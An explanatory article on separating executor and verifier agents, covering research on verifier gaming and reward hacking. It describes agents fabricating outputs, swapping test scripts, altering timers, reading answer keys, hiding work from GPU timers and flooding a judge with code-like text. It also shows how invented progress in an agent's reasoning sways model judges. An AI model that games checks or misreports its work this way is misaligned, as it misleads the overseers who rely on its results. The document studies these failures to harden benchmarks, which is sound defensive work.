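# How well a separate verifier holds up against an AI agent optimised to pass it

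## What executors and verifiers are, and why they are kept apart

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a web page, and reading what comes back. Many systems built on agents split the work between an *executor*, which carries out the task, and a *verifier*, which decides whether to accept the result. The verifier may be a short program, a second language model or another agent. Developers use its verdict to train the executor, choose among several attempts, or decide when a run can stop. Each of these uses moves the executor's output towards whatever the verifier accepts, but acceptance is only a stand-in for *correctness*, which means that the work does what somebody wanted.

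Suppose an online shop has a script that writes each day's orders to a spreadsheet file. The owner notices that customers entered as "surname, first name" are missing from the file and asks an agent, the executor, to repair the script. The script in fact loses any order with a comma in the name or address. The executor reads the script, changes a few lines (a "patch"), runs it and reports that the export now works. Something else then has to decide whether to accept the patch.

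### Four ways to check the same patch

The simplest verifier is a test program. Here it would run the repaired script on perhaps twenty sample orders and compare the output with the file that a correct script would produce. The test is fast and repeatable, and a confident report from the executor does not affect its verdict. But it covers only what its author thought of. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with model-written versions and ran the projects' own test suites. Manual inspection of all 212 changes showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

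Other tasks end in an answer. Suppose the owner also asks how many orders the script lost last month, and somebody has already worked out that it lost 214. A model can compare the executor's answer with this reference and accept "two hundred and fourteen", which a plain text match would reject. The comparison is easy, but it can give the wrong result if the reference is wrong. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on training agents for complex work, warns that agreement among a generated task, its tests and its reference solution proves little, since all three may share an error.

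A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a model marks one by one. For the export, the criteria might be that names with commas come through intact, that the patch leaves the price columns alone, and that the owner could follow the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe rubrics as increasingly popular both for benchmarks and for training rewards. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 cases. Some criteria are negative, so a response that meets them loses points. Rubrics can cover qualities that no test program can measure, but every mark is a model's opinion.

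A verifier that is an agent with tools can open the delivered folder, run the export on orders it chooses and count the rows. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a verifier. It derives a list of requirements from the task, runs checks against the delivered files and withholds a pass where it cannot get evidence. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. On 36 tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed, so it mattered which one the verifier ranked first. The agent ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of these tasks. A verifier that ran on the same model but only read the record of each attempt did so on 24. The comparison may favour the agent somewhat, because a passing attempt that only tied for first place also counted as a success.

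### Accepted errors and the false-accept rate

A verifier can err by rejecting a good patch, which wastes work, or by accepting a bad one. Wrong work that the verifier accepts is an *accepted error*. The *false-accept rate*, which papers usually call the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers of a given kind that the verifier accepts. The table gives invented figures for 100 patches to the export script. A test program checks the patches using sample orders that have commas in the names but not in the addresses.

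| Patch | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Wrong: still loses names with commas | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong: repairs names, still loses addresses with commas | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All wrong patches | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The overall false-accept rate is 25%. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is a separate figure, 10 in 67, or about 15%. The 25% is an average over two kinds of mistake, so it depends on how often the executor makes each. If training taught the executor to repair names and stop there, all 40 wrong patches could fall in the third row, and the false-accept rate would then be 100% without any change to the tests.

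*Verifier gaming* means raising the verifier's score without raising correctness. It is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward, and it requires no tampering with the verifier. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that checked only whether each train received the right label accepted the list. To find out whether training could cause this, the researchers trained two identical models with different verifiers. Under the label-checking verifier, a gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept widening. The other verifier renamed the trains before checking, which made a list of names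 useless, and the gap stayed near zero.

Measured error rates vary considerably. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier, and compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of fixed grading scripts. Verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that the scripts failed. Many runs ended without a verdict, and counting those as rejections lowers the figure to 22.3%. The verifiers rejected fewer than 19% of good submissions.

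*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the opposite error: models often reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, a test in which twelve models reviewed matched correct and buggy hardware modules. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. So model verifiers are not inherently lenient. Part of the difference may depend on what the verifier is shown. Kim and colleagues read 384 false accepts and found, among other patterns, verifiers that approved without opening the evidence and verifiers that repeated the executor's own claim to have finished.

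### Why the executor does not mark its own work

The most direct reason to split the roles is that models judge their own work leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches for real software bugs and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When the patch arrived in a new conversation, as material from the user, the ratings scored 0.99 at separating working patches from broken ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, the score fell to 0.89, mostly because the model rated broken patches higher. Telling a model that it was the author made little difference. The ratings depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, so using a fresh context is an easy way to remove part of the problem.

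A judge can still favour its own work when it marks against objective criteria. Pombal and colleagues turned the hidden unit tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, into rubric criteria, so that running the code showed which marks were right. Most of the twelve judges were more likely to pass a criterion that the program had failed if they had written the program themselves. GPT-5 showed the largest gap, wrongly passing failed criteria about 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, at 97%, so a good overall score can hide mistakes concentrated on the judge's own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early studies of self-preference did not separate bias from quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right. The objection applies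 less to Pombal and colleagues' measure, which counts only criteria that the program objectively failed.

A further reason is that checking often takes less work than doing. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by the AI researcher Wei in July 2025, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Preparation can widen the difference. Once somebody has written good tests for the export script, those tests can check a thousand patches in minutes. Wei also names exceptions. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to do, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to evaluate.

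*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that training on verifiable rewards takes as its working premise that verifying is easier than generating. It adds that the comparisons behind this premise assume somebody has already supplied the standard to check against. Writing that standard is itself a generation task, since whoever writes the export tests has to think of addresses. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the premise to the psychology of memory, where people recognise more than they can recall, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. It also cites work in which models generate better than they verify.

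Optimisation weakens the premise further. The rules of sudoku fully determine whether a grid is correct, so it doesn't matter how the grid was produced. The export tests check only a sample of the behaviour that matters. They need to catch only common mistakes when an ordinary programmer writes the patch, but when an executor has had thousands of tries at being accepted, they need to catch every wrong patch it could produce. That is much harder than recognising a correct patch.

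Accounting and computer security adopted the same division long before language models. NIST, the US standards agency, defines separation of duty as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. In its example, the person who authorises a paycheck must not also prepare it. The US Government Accountability Office includes segregation of duties in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, and the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* lists software development and testing as jobs for different people. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents by giving each one different information. One checking agent sees a draft and its sources, while a critic cannot retrieve the sources.

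The analogy is weaker when the executor and verifier are copies of one model. The Missouri rule describes separation as protection against misuse "without collusion", which assumes that two people would have to conspire. Two copies of a model can fail together without conspiring, by making the same mistake.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a *harness* for building whole applications without human help. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, passes files along and decides what runs next. In this one, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator, which is the executor, writes the application one feature at a time. An evaluator, which is the verifier, uses a browser-control tool to click through the running application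 as a user would, then marks it against criteria with fixed thresholds. If any mark is below its threshold, that stage of the work fails and the generator receives a detailed list of what went wrong. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. For one stage of a game-making program, the agreement contained 27 criteria.

Rajasekaran split the roles because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also a language model, and it was still too lenient towards language models' output. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran searched its logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. Separation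 gave Anthropic a verifier it could tune, and making a standalone evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

The case is only suggestive evidence that a verifier improves results. Given the same one-sentence request, a single agent built a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls, while the full harness built one that worked, at over 20 times the cost. But each was run only once, the engineer who designed the system judged the results, and the harness had a planner as well as an evaluator. With the later model Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth its cost only on the parts of a build that the generator could not yet do reliably alone.

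Kim and colleagues compared teams with and without a verifier on 155 tasks, and the teams scored 5.5 points higher without one. Their verifiers read evidence from the executor and had no direct access to the workspace, whereas Anthropic's evaluator had been repeatedly tuned and used the live application. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between the results.

### How the verdict reaches the executor

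*Optimisation pressure* is how far the executor's output has moved towards whatever the verifier accepts. Researchers can measure it, and it arises in three ways.

Reinforcement learning changes the executor itself. The executor produces answers, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the executor so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the executor samples a group of answers. In the standard form, the algorithm calculates each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the executor writes eight patches, and the tests give 1 to each patch they accept and 0 to the rest. If they accept three, each of the three gets a weight of about +1.3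 and each of the others about −0.8. If they accept only one, that patch gets about +2.6, the highest weight possible in a group of eight. Weighting rare successes heavily helps the executor start learning hard tasks. But if the executor cannot yet solve a task and the tests accept one wrong patch, that patch gets the same maximum weight.

Best-of-*n* selection does not change the model. The executor makes *n* attempts and the verifier keeps the one with the highest score. More attempts raise the chance that one of them is right, but also the chance that a wrong one scores highly. The choice can depend on small differences in score. In a study by Sun and colleagues, a record-reading verifier scored 139 of 180 attempts between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between the top two scores for a task was 0.049.

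Retrying puts pressure on the verifier within a single run. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system in which a planner writes the checks for each subtask, some as test code and some as instructions for a model. An output that fails any check goes back to the executor with the error message or the model's explanation. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan, which it can do up to five times. This helps when the checks are good. On a set of hard programming problems, scored by the benchmark's own tests, replanning raised accuracy from 31% to 41%. A comparison system, whose verifier had only the subtask's instructions to judge by, gained nothing from replanning on those problems.

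Retrying also gives a weak verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If an executor cannot solve the task and the verifier has a false-accept rate of 25%, the verifier will accept a wrong answer within three independent attempts 58% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the executor learns from the feedback what the verifier objected to. Some executors use that information to fix the error, while others only patch the answer to avoid the objection.

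### Workspace, evidence and judgement

Two agents called executor and verifier may be separate in some ways but not in others. Separation matters most in their workspace, evidence and judgement.

Separate workspaces limit what the executor and the verifier can each change. If the executor can edit the sample orders or the test program, a pass is no evidence that the export script works. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles were set only by instructions with teams whose roles the operating system enforced, with each agent in its own container. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times under instructions alone, compared with 72 times under enforcement. The pass rates were statistically indistinguishable, so someone looking only at results would not have noticed that verifiers were stepping outside their role.

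Separation of evidence concerns what the verifier looks at. A log of the executor's commands is better evidence than its claim that "the export now works", and a file that the verifier produces by running the script itself is better still. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. In its system, the executor's report cannot close a task. A verifier that shares none of the executor's reasoning takes a fresh look at the screen and checks that the requested change is there and that protected records are unchanged. Sun and colleagues similarly never let recorded commands settle a requirement about the delivered files. They also have a model write the requirements without seeing the executor's work, so that the executor cannot shrink the goal to something like passing the tests it was given. In Anthropic's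 system, by contrast, the generator proposed the terms of its own contract, subject to the evaluator's review.

Separation of judgement is the extent to which the verifier and the executor make different mistakes. Giving the verifier a fresh conversation provides some separation, and using a different model or a different author for the tests may provide more. This is the hardest of the three kinds to inspect, because it doesn't show up in file permissions or logs. In the shop's case, an executor that takes the owner's message literally will repair names and leave addresses alone. A second copy of the same model, asked to write tests from the same message, may well put commas only in the names. Orders with commas in their addresses would then still be missing, even if the test folder were locked and the verifier ran the script itself.

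## Keeping the executor out of the grading workspace

*Workspace separation* means that the executor cannot alter the code, files or clock that produce the verdict. Locking the test folder is a basic form of this, but it is rarely enough. Many benchmarks run their tests in the container where the executor has just been working. A container behaves like a small computer with its own files and programs, and the tests rely on many of them. In the shop's case, the test program needs software to run the repaired export script, a tool to compare two spreadsheets and a place to write the result. An executor with full control of the container could leave the tests unchanged and still pass them by replacing the comparison tool with one that always reports a match.

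A more thorough design grades the work in a clean copy of the environment, into which the verifier copies only the files that the task asked for. The verifier usually still has to run the executor's code, so that code needs limits too. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, the verifier rebuilds each program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. Before computing the reward, it ends any process that the submission left running.

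### Tampering, leaked answers and weak checks

Separation defends against *tampering*, in which the executor changes how the verifier grades its work. It does not help when an untampered verifier accepts bad work, as when the shop's tests passed patches that still lost addresses. An executor can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, calls this "solution contamination". In its logs, it found models that had looked up walkthroughs for security challenges online.

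Protecting the grading program from tampering does not stop the executor from training on the held-out data. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on tasks in which an executor trains a small model and a program scores it on held-out data. When they computed the score with a protected copy of the program, tampering stopped working, but the executor could still train on the held-out data. When they protected only the data, tampering worked every time. Both defences were needed to stop both kinds of attack.

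Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, examined 419 exploit attempts on 178 tasks to estimate which ones a separate grading environment would have prevented. For tampering and leaks, it would have blocked every recorded route on 82% to 95% of the affected tasks, depending on the type. It would have blocked none of the routes that relied on a verifier treating a crash or timeout as a pass, or on checks that failed to test what the task was meant to require.

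In two of the reported cases, the executor got past a verifier that was already isolated. In one, it had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language with software that checks proofs. The verifier rebuilt the proof from scratch in a clean environment, but the submitted files contained a setting that switched off the essential check. In the other, the executor had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository and submitted them in the required format. In another run on that task, the executor did the work honestly and earned the same reward, because the verifier received only the final file.

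Weak checks account for many successful exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which models passed the verifiers of command-line tasks without doing the tasks as intended. The table shows the main classes, and one run can belong to several.

| What the executor did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no real logic behind the result | 2,243 |
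| Fabricated the expected output | 1,071 |
| Met the letter of the instructions but not their intent | 849 |
| Read the verifier's code or an answer key | 529 |
| Replaced or altered system programs or libraries | 428 |
| Altered shared files or other state indirectly | 322 |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 |

### Audits of command-line benchmarks

Those 3,632 runs come from an audit that three papers with overlapping authors report differently. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, and did not show them the verifier's code. A language model then sorted the passing runs into exploits and honest solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

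*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reported that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were exploitable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reported 409 of 1,860 (22%). Most of the tasks come from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, and the rest come from four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0.

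| Paper | Tasks | Exploitable | In SETA | In the other four | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The totals differ because some benchmarks share tasks, and the June paper counts 108 of them twice. The October paper also lists 86 more exploitable tasks, all outside SETA, but it doesn't explain the increase, and the number of exploit runs is unchanged. The two percentages are therefore better read as a rough range than as a sign that the tasks became easier to exploit. Terminal-Bench has also changed since then, with 28 of its 89 tasks revised in version 2.1 after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

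An attacker that can read the grading code does far better than these percentages suggest. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent that studies a benchmark's code, looks for eight classes of flaw and writes an exploit. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing real software. Its grader took test results from a container that the submission could alter, so one added file could turn failures into passes.

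### How the hardening loop works

*Hardening* means finding and repairing ways to pass a verifier without doing the task. One repair is often not enough, because it can block one way and leave others open. In one SETA task, the executor has to set up a virtual display with three resolutions, and models passed it in three unrelated ways. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions.

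Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. both automate the work with a loop of language models that edits test programs. A verifier that is itself a trained model would need retraining instead. The October version first separates the grading environment from the one where the task is solved. It runs a known correct solution in a disposable container, records which files change, and uses them to list the files that may enter a clean container for grading. The list is deliberately broad at first and usually includes the whole working directory. A model then confirms that it can still solve the task.

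Next, an attacker model gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code and the list of files, but cannot edit them. A judge model sets aside any attempt that solves the task honestly. If an exploit succeeds, a fixer model analyses it and proposes a repair to the verifier, the executor's environment or the list of files.

The repair then has to pass three checks. A reviewer model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter what the task requires. The system replays a stored set of honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a model that has seen neither the verifier nor a solution attempts the task from the original instructions. If any check fails, the fixer receives the evidence and tries again. If the repair passes all three, the attacker targets the repaired version next. The loop stops when the attacker no longer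 succeeds or after 15 rounds.

In one SETA task, the attacker changed targets as the fixer hardened the verifier. The executor had to repair a program that shuts down a group of worker processes, first by requesting that they stop and then by force. The attacker initially wrote fake shutdown messages to the log, so the fixer made the verifier monitor the processes directly. The attacker then had the submitted program rewrite the one worker that ignored stop requests so that it obeyed them, and later replaced the workers with fake processes. The fixer eventually ran the submission under a restricted account that could not change the workers' files. With access to the verifier's code, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on the separated version but in none of three on the hardened one.

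### What separation and repair each achieve

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, hardened the tasks. Three stronger models then attacked each task in its original, separated and hardened states. Some attackers had no hints, some had descriptions of eight published exploits, and some had the verifier's source code. The table gives Claude Opus 5's *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that passed the verifier without doing the task. The last row gives the share of honest attempts that passed.

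| Claude Opus 5, per attempt | Original | Separated | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone defeats most of the known exploits. All eight hijack something in the shared container, for example by replacing the program that launches the tests or by leaving a process behind to swap the test script. Those changes don't carry over to a clean container. After separation, attackers with the list of exploits did worse than attackers with no hints, probably because they were drawn to listed tricks that no longer worked.

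Separation did little to stop an attacker that could read the verifier. Such an attacker can submit files that satisfy the specific checks it has read, without tampering with the grading environment. For GPT-5.6-Sol, another of the three attackers, the success rate with source code rose from 82.4% before separation to 89.9% after it. Repair lowered the rates for all three models, but at least one of Opus 5's three attempts with source code still succeeded on 71.6% of the hardened tasks.

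Repair is also a poor substitute for moving the grading out of the executor's workspace. When the researchers ran the full loop without first moving the grading, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts with known exploits, compared with 5.2% when they did both. Similarly, in the June experiments, Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 Terminal-Bench tasks while the tests still ran in the executor's container, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with the same eight exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. Leaving a process behind to swap the test script worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% after.

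Both steps were less effective on 155 SETA tasks. Opus 5's success rate without hints fell from 90.1% to 62.8% after separation and 35.1% after hardening. With source code, its rate after hardening was 74.2%. These results may be closer to what a developer would face in training, since SETA exists to produce training tasks in bulk. None of these rates measures how common weaknesses are, because the researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses. For instance, they chose the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks because Luna could both solve and exploit them.

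### One repair or many rounds

To test whether the repeated rounds matter, Zeng and colleagues also tried a single repair, giving the fixer up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task at once. With the same three checks in place, Opus 5's attacks with source code then succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without the checks, the attack success rate after a single repair was lower, at 72.5%, but the success rate of honest attempts also fell, from 93.8% to 83.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the loop, which cost about six times as much as the single repair ($1.45 a task against $0.24).

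A repair can expose a weakness that earlier attacks did not need. One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The single repair added the verifier's own tests, but they relied on a comparison function that submitted code could alter. In the loop, the attacker found this weakness, and the fixer wrote a separate comparison function. The attacker overwrote that function too, so the fixer built the comparison into the tests. Opus 5 with source code beat the single-repair version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

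Later rounds brought smaller gains. With source code, Opus 5's success rate was 96.1% before the first round, 76.8% after two, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Without hints, almost all of the improvement came in the first five rounds.

The attacker inside the loop was weaker than the models the loop was preparing for, but compensated by reading the verifier's source code. When the researchers removed the loop attacker's access to the source, Opus 5, which could read it, had a final success rate of 91.2%. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark that scores programs on how much faster they run than a reference program. An attacker that read the scoring formula slowed the reference down instead, and obtained a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, never tried this in 49 attempts without the source.

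Hiding the verifier's code from the loop's attacker can even make things worse. In one of the June experiments, the success rate of known exploits rose from 43% to 51% after a loop whose attacker couldn't see the code. The attacker had never tried exploits of that type, so the fixer didn't block them, and the repairs added new mechanisms that the exploits could hijack.

### When the score depends on a clock

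KernelBench shows why the definition of workspace separation includes the clock. Its tasks are to write fast programs for a graphics processor, or GPU. If the verifier measures time inside the same process as the submission, the submission can alter the timing function so that it records almost no elapsed time.

The June paper reports that hardening cut the attack success rate to 0% on one task, which shares its verifier with the other hardened tasks. Before hardening, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62% of the time with published exploits and 76% without hints, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 61% of the time without hints. But the attackers never saw the hardened verifier or received any feedback from it. The researchers collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the defences.

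The October paper moved the timing to a separate process and tested 53 KernelBench tasks. When Opus 5 had no hints, separation alone reduced its success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%, and hardening reduced it to zero. When it had source code, its success rate was still 92.5% after separation and 81.1% after hardening. The two papers used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that the zero success rates depend on the attacker not knowing what the verifier checks.

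In one of these tasks, the executor had to average a large table of numbers. The attacker returned correct results when the verifier checked them, but skipped the calculation and returned zeros during timed runs. The fixer made the verifier check every timed result. Because every timed run used the same input, the attacker then calculated the answer once and reused it. After the fixer supplied fresh input for each run, the attacker failed three times and the loop labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 later beat the verifier without tampering with the GPU timer, by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the timer did not count it.

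### Repairs that reject honest work

On KernelBench, the final hardened verifier from the June loop rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. The fixer had blocked the exploits, but also the standard method for loading custom GPU code, which the task instructions showed. To save time, the researchers had tested each repair with a fixed reference solution instead of having a model solve the task again. The reference didn't use the blocked method, so it still passed. A model later relaxed two of the defences, which raised the pass rates for honest solutions to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus without letting any of the recorded attacks through again.

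On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues had a model attempt each repaired task, but the pass rate for honest attempts still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the executor had to debug a statistical program. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This caught submissions that faked success but also rejected honest ones that used a slightly different formula.

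The stronger checks in the October loop largely avoided this on Terminal-Bench. With none of the three checks, Opus 5's honest success rate would have ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%. The fresh attempt caught problems that replaying old solutions missed. In an image-classification task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new honest solution needed a file that the fixer had removed from the list of files for grading. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer put the file back on the list. The losses were larger on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% on the original tasks to 84.5% on the hardened ones.

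Rejecting honest work can also do damage during training. An executor gets no reward for a valid solution that the verifier blocks, so training pushes it towards the approaches the fixer happened to allow.

Fixing the tests cannot help when the evidence is missing. One Terminal-Bench task asks the executor to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside a container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need different infrastructure.

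### Prompted attacks and long training

All of these success rates come from models that researchers told to cheat, usually with a few attempts at each task. Nobody gives that instruction in training, and these rates don't measure how often current models cheat without it. But an executor in training may attempt similar tasks thousands of times.

It is unclear which row of the Opus 5 table best predicts the outcome. Attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time without hints and 63.1% of the time when the attacker had the source code. An executor in training normally cannot read the verifier, but over many attempts it can learn from its rewards what the verifier checks. That could move it some way towards the position of an attacker with the source code.

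The 12.1% is also an average over very uneven tasks. Without hints, Opus 5 succeeded at least once on only 18 of the 102 hardened tasks (17.6%), but about two-thirds of its attempts on those 18 succeeded. An executor that began to cheat on those tasks would often be rewarded, even though every attempt on the other 84 failed.

Both teams suggest running the loop during training, so that the attacks and repairs keep pace with the executor. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of hardened verifiers on training to future work.

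## What the verifier reads, and who wrote it

A clean grading container stops the executor from changing the verifier's code, but the executor can still influence the verdict if the verifier judges the work from the executor's own description of it.

Separation of evidence requires the verifier to base its verdict on information the executor did not write. Suppose the agent that repaired the shop's export script reports that all 214 lost orders now appear in the file. That report is an *account*, as are the agent's reasoning, its closing summary and any log it keeps. If the verifier runs the script itself and counts the rows, the count is an *observation*.

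The harness automatically records each command in a run along with its output. The executor writes the command but usually not the output. A database's response to a query, for example, is good evidence of what the database held. But if the executor runs a command that just prints "all tests passed", the harness records that line as output too, even though it is only the executor's claim.

### Changing only the reasoning

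*Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the agent's account of its work to test how far that account can sway a verifier. The researchers took 800 recorded runs of agents working on websites and had a language model rewrite the reasoning before each action. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so the correct verdict did too. Nine models that can read images then judged the runs.

One task was to find a hot-spring package in the Japanese town of Beppu starting on 30 March. The executor clicked on 31 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the run as a failure for that reason. In the rewritten version, the executor reported that it had selected 30 March and that the site had confirmed the date. Gemini then marked the run as a success, although the wrong click was still in the record.

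The researchers tried five kinds of rewrite. Two changed only the tone, making the executor sound more confident or more careful. The other three invented progress, blamed website faults that didn't exist, or redescribed the task so that the executor's actions seemed to fulfil it. Inventing progress did the most damage on average. The table shows its effect on four of the nine verifiers, and how much of that effect remained when the verifier was warned not to trust the executor's reasoning.

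| Verifier | False-accept rate, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress | Rise with invented progress and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90%, is relative. GPT-4o's false-accept rate, for example, went from 29% to about 56%. A change of tone alone typically added 5 to 10 percentage points. A verifier's accuracy on the original runs was a poor guide to how much its false-accept rate would rise. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score (a measure that combines the share of successes a verifier recognises with the share of its passes that are right), yet GPT-4o's false-accept rate rose more than three times as much. Difficulty in reading images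 explains only part of the rise. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress still added 17.5 points to GPT-4o's rate.

Rewriting the text afterwards is artificial, so the researchers also ran two live agents on 50 tasks. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The two succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o's verdicts overstated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points. Training an executor on such verdicts would favour whatever phrasing the verifier accepted more often, even if the executor had no plan to deceive anyone.

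One remedy, hiding the reasoning from the verifier, removes the false claims but also information that helps the verifier interpret a bare list of clicks. Without the reasoning, the share of truly successful runs that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 percentage points. Across the verifiers, the remedies that best resisted the rewrites also caused the most good work to be rejected. The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly made the verifiers stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

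GPT-5 supplied the correct verdicts for 500 of the 800 runs behind these results, and the researchers checked its verdicts against one person's on only 50 tasks. They tested only remedies that leave the verifier's training unchanged.

### An exploit that training discovered

In those experiments, people decided what the misleading text should do. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an executor came up with misleading text itself during training. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta, set in a simulated phone with apps for email, calendars and shopping. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of reference actions. Details such as which email to answer must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text means the same as the reference text.

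The researchers used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. Some tasks were searches, such as finding which city most of the user's friends live in. In a search, the only action to compare is the final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on the language model's judgment of that message. The executor learned to fill the message with text resembling increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model and led it to accept wrong answers.

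Froger and colleagues then added a "style" check, which judges how the message is written, without reference to the task. This stopped the exploit in later experiments, and they report no further gaming. Their account is brief and gives no rates, so it shows that the exploit can arise in training but not how often.

The judging model had the reference answer throughout, so the standard of correctness did not come from the executor, as separation of evidence requires. The executor's text still disrupted the comparison. The verifier could not have avoided reading that text, because in a search task the executor's message is the work to be checked.

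A verifier can still rely less on a model's reading by using exact comparisons, which leave less room for persuasion. The Gaia2 verifier, which uses such comparisons, agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model that judged each run as a whole agreed on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. However, agreement on a labelled sample is weak evidence of how well a verifier handles text that training has shaped to pass.

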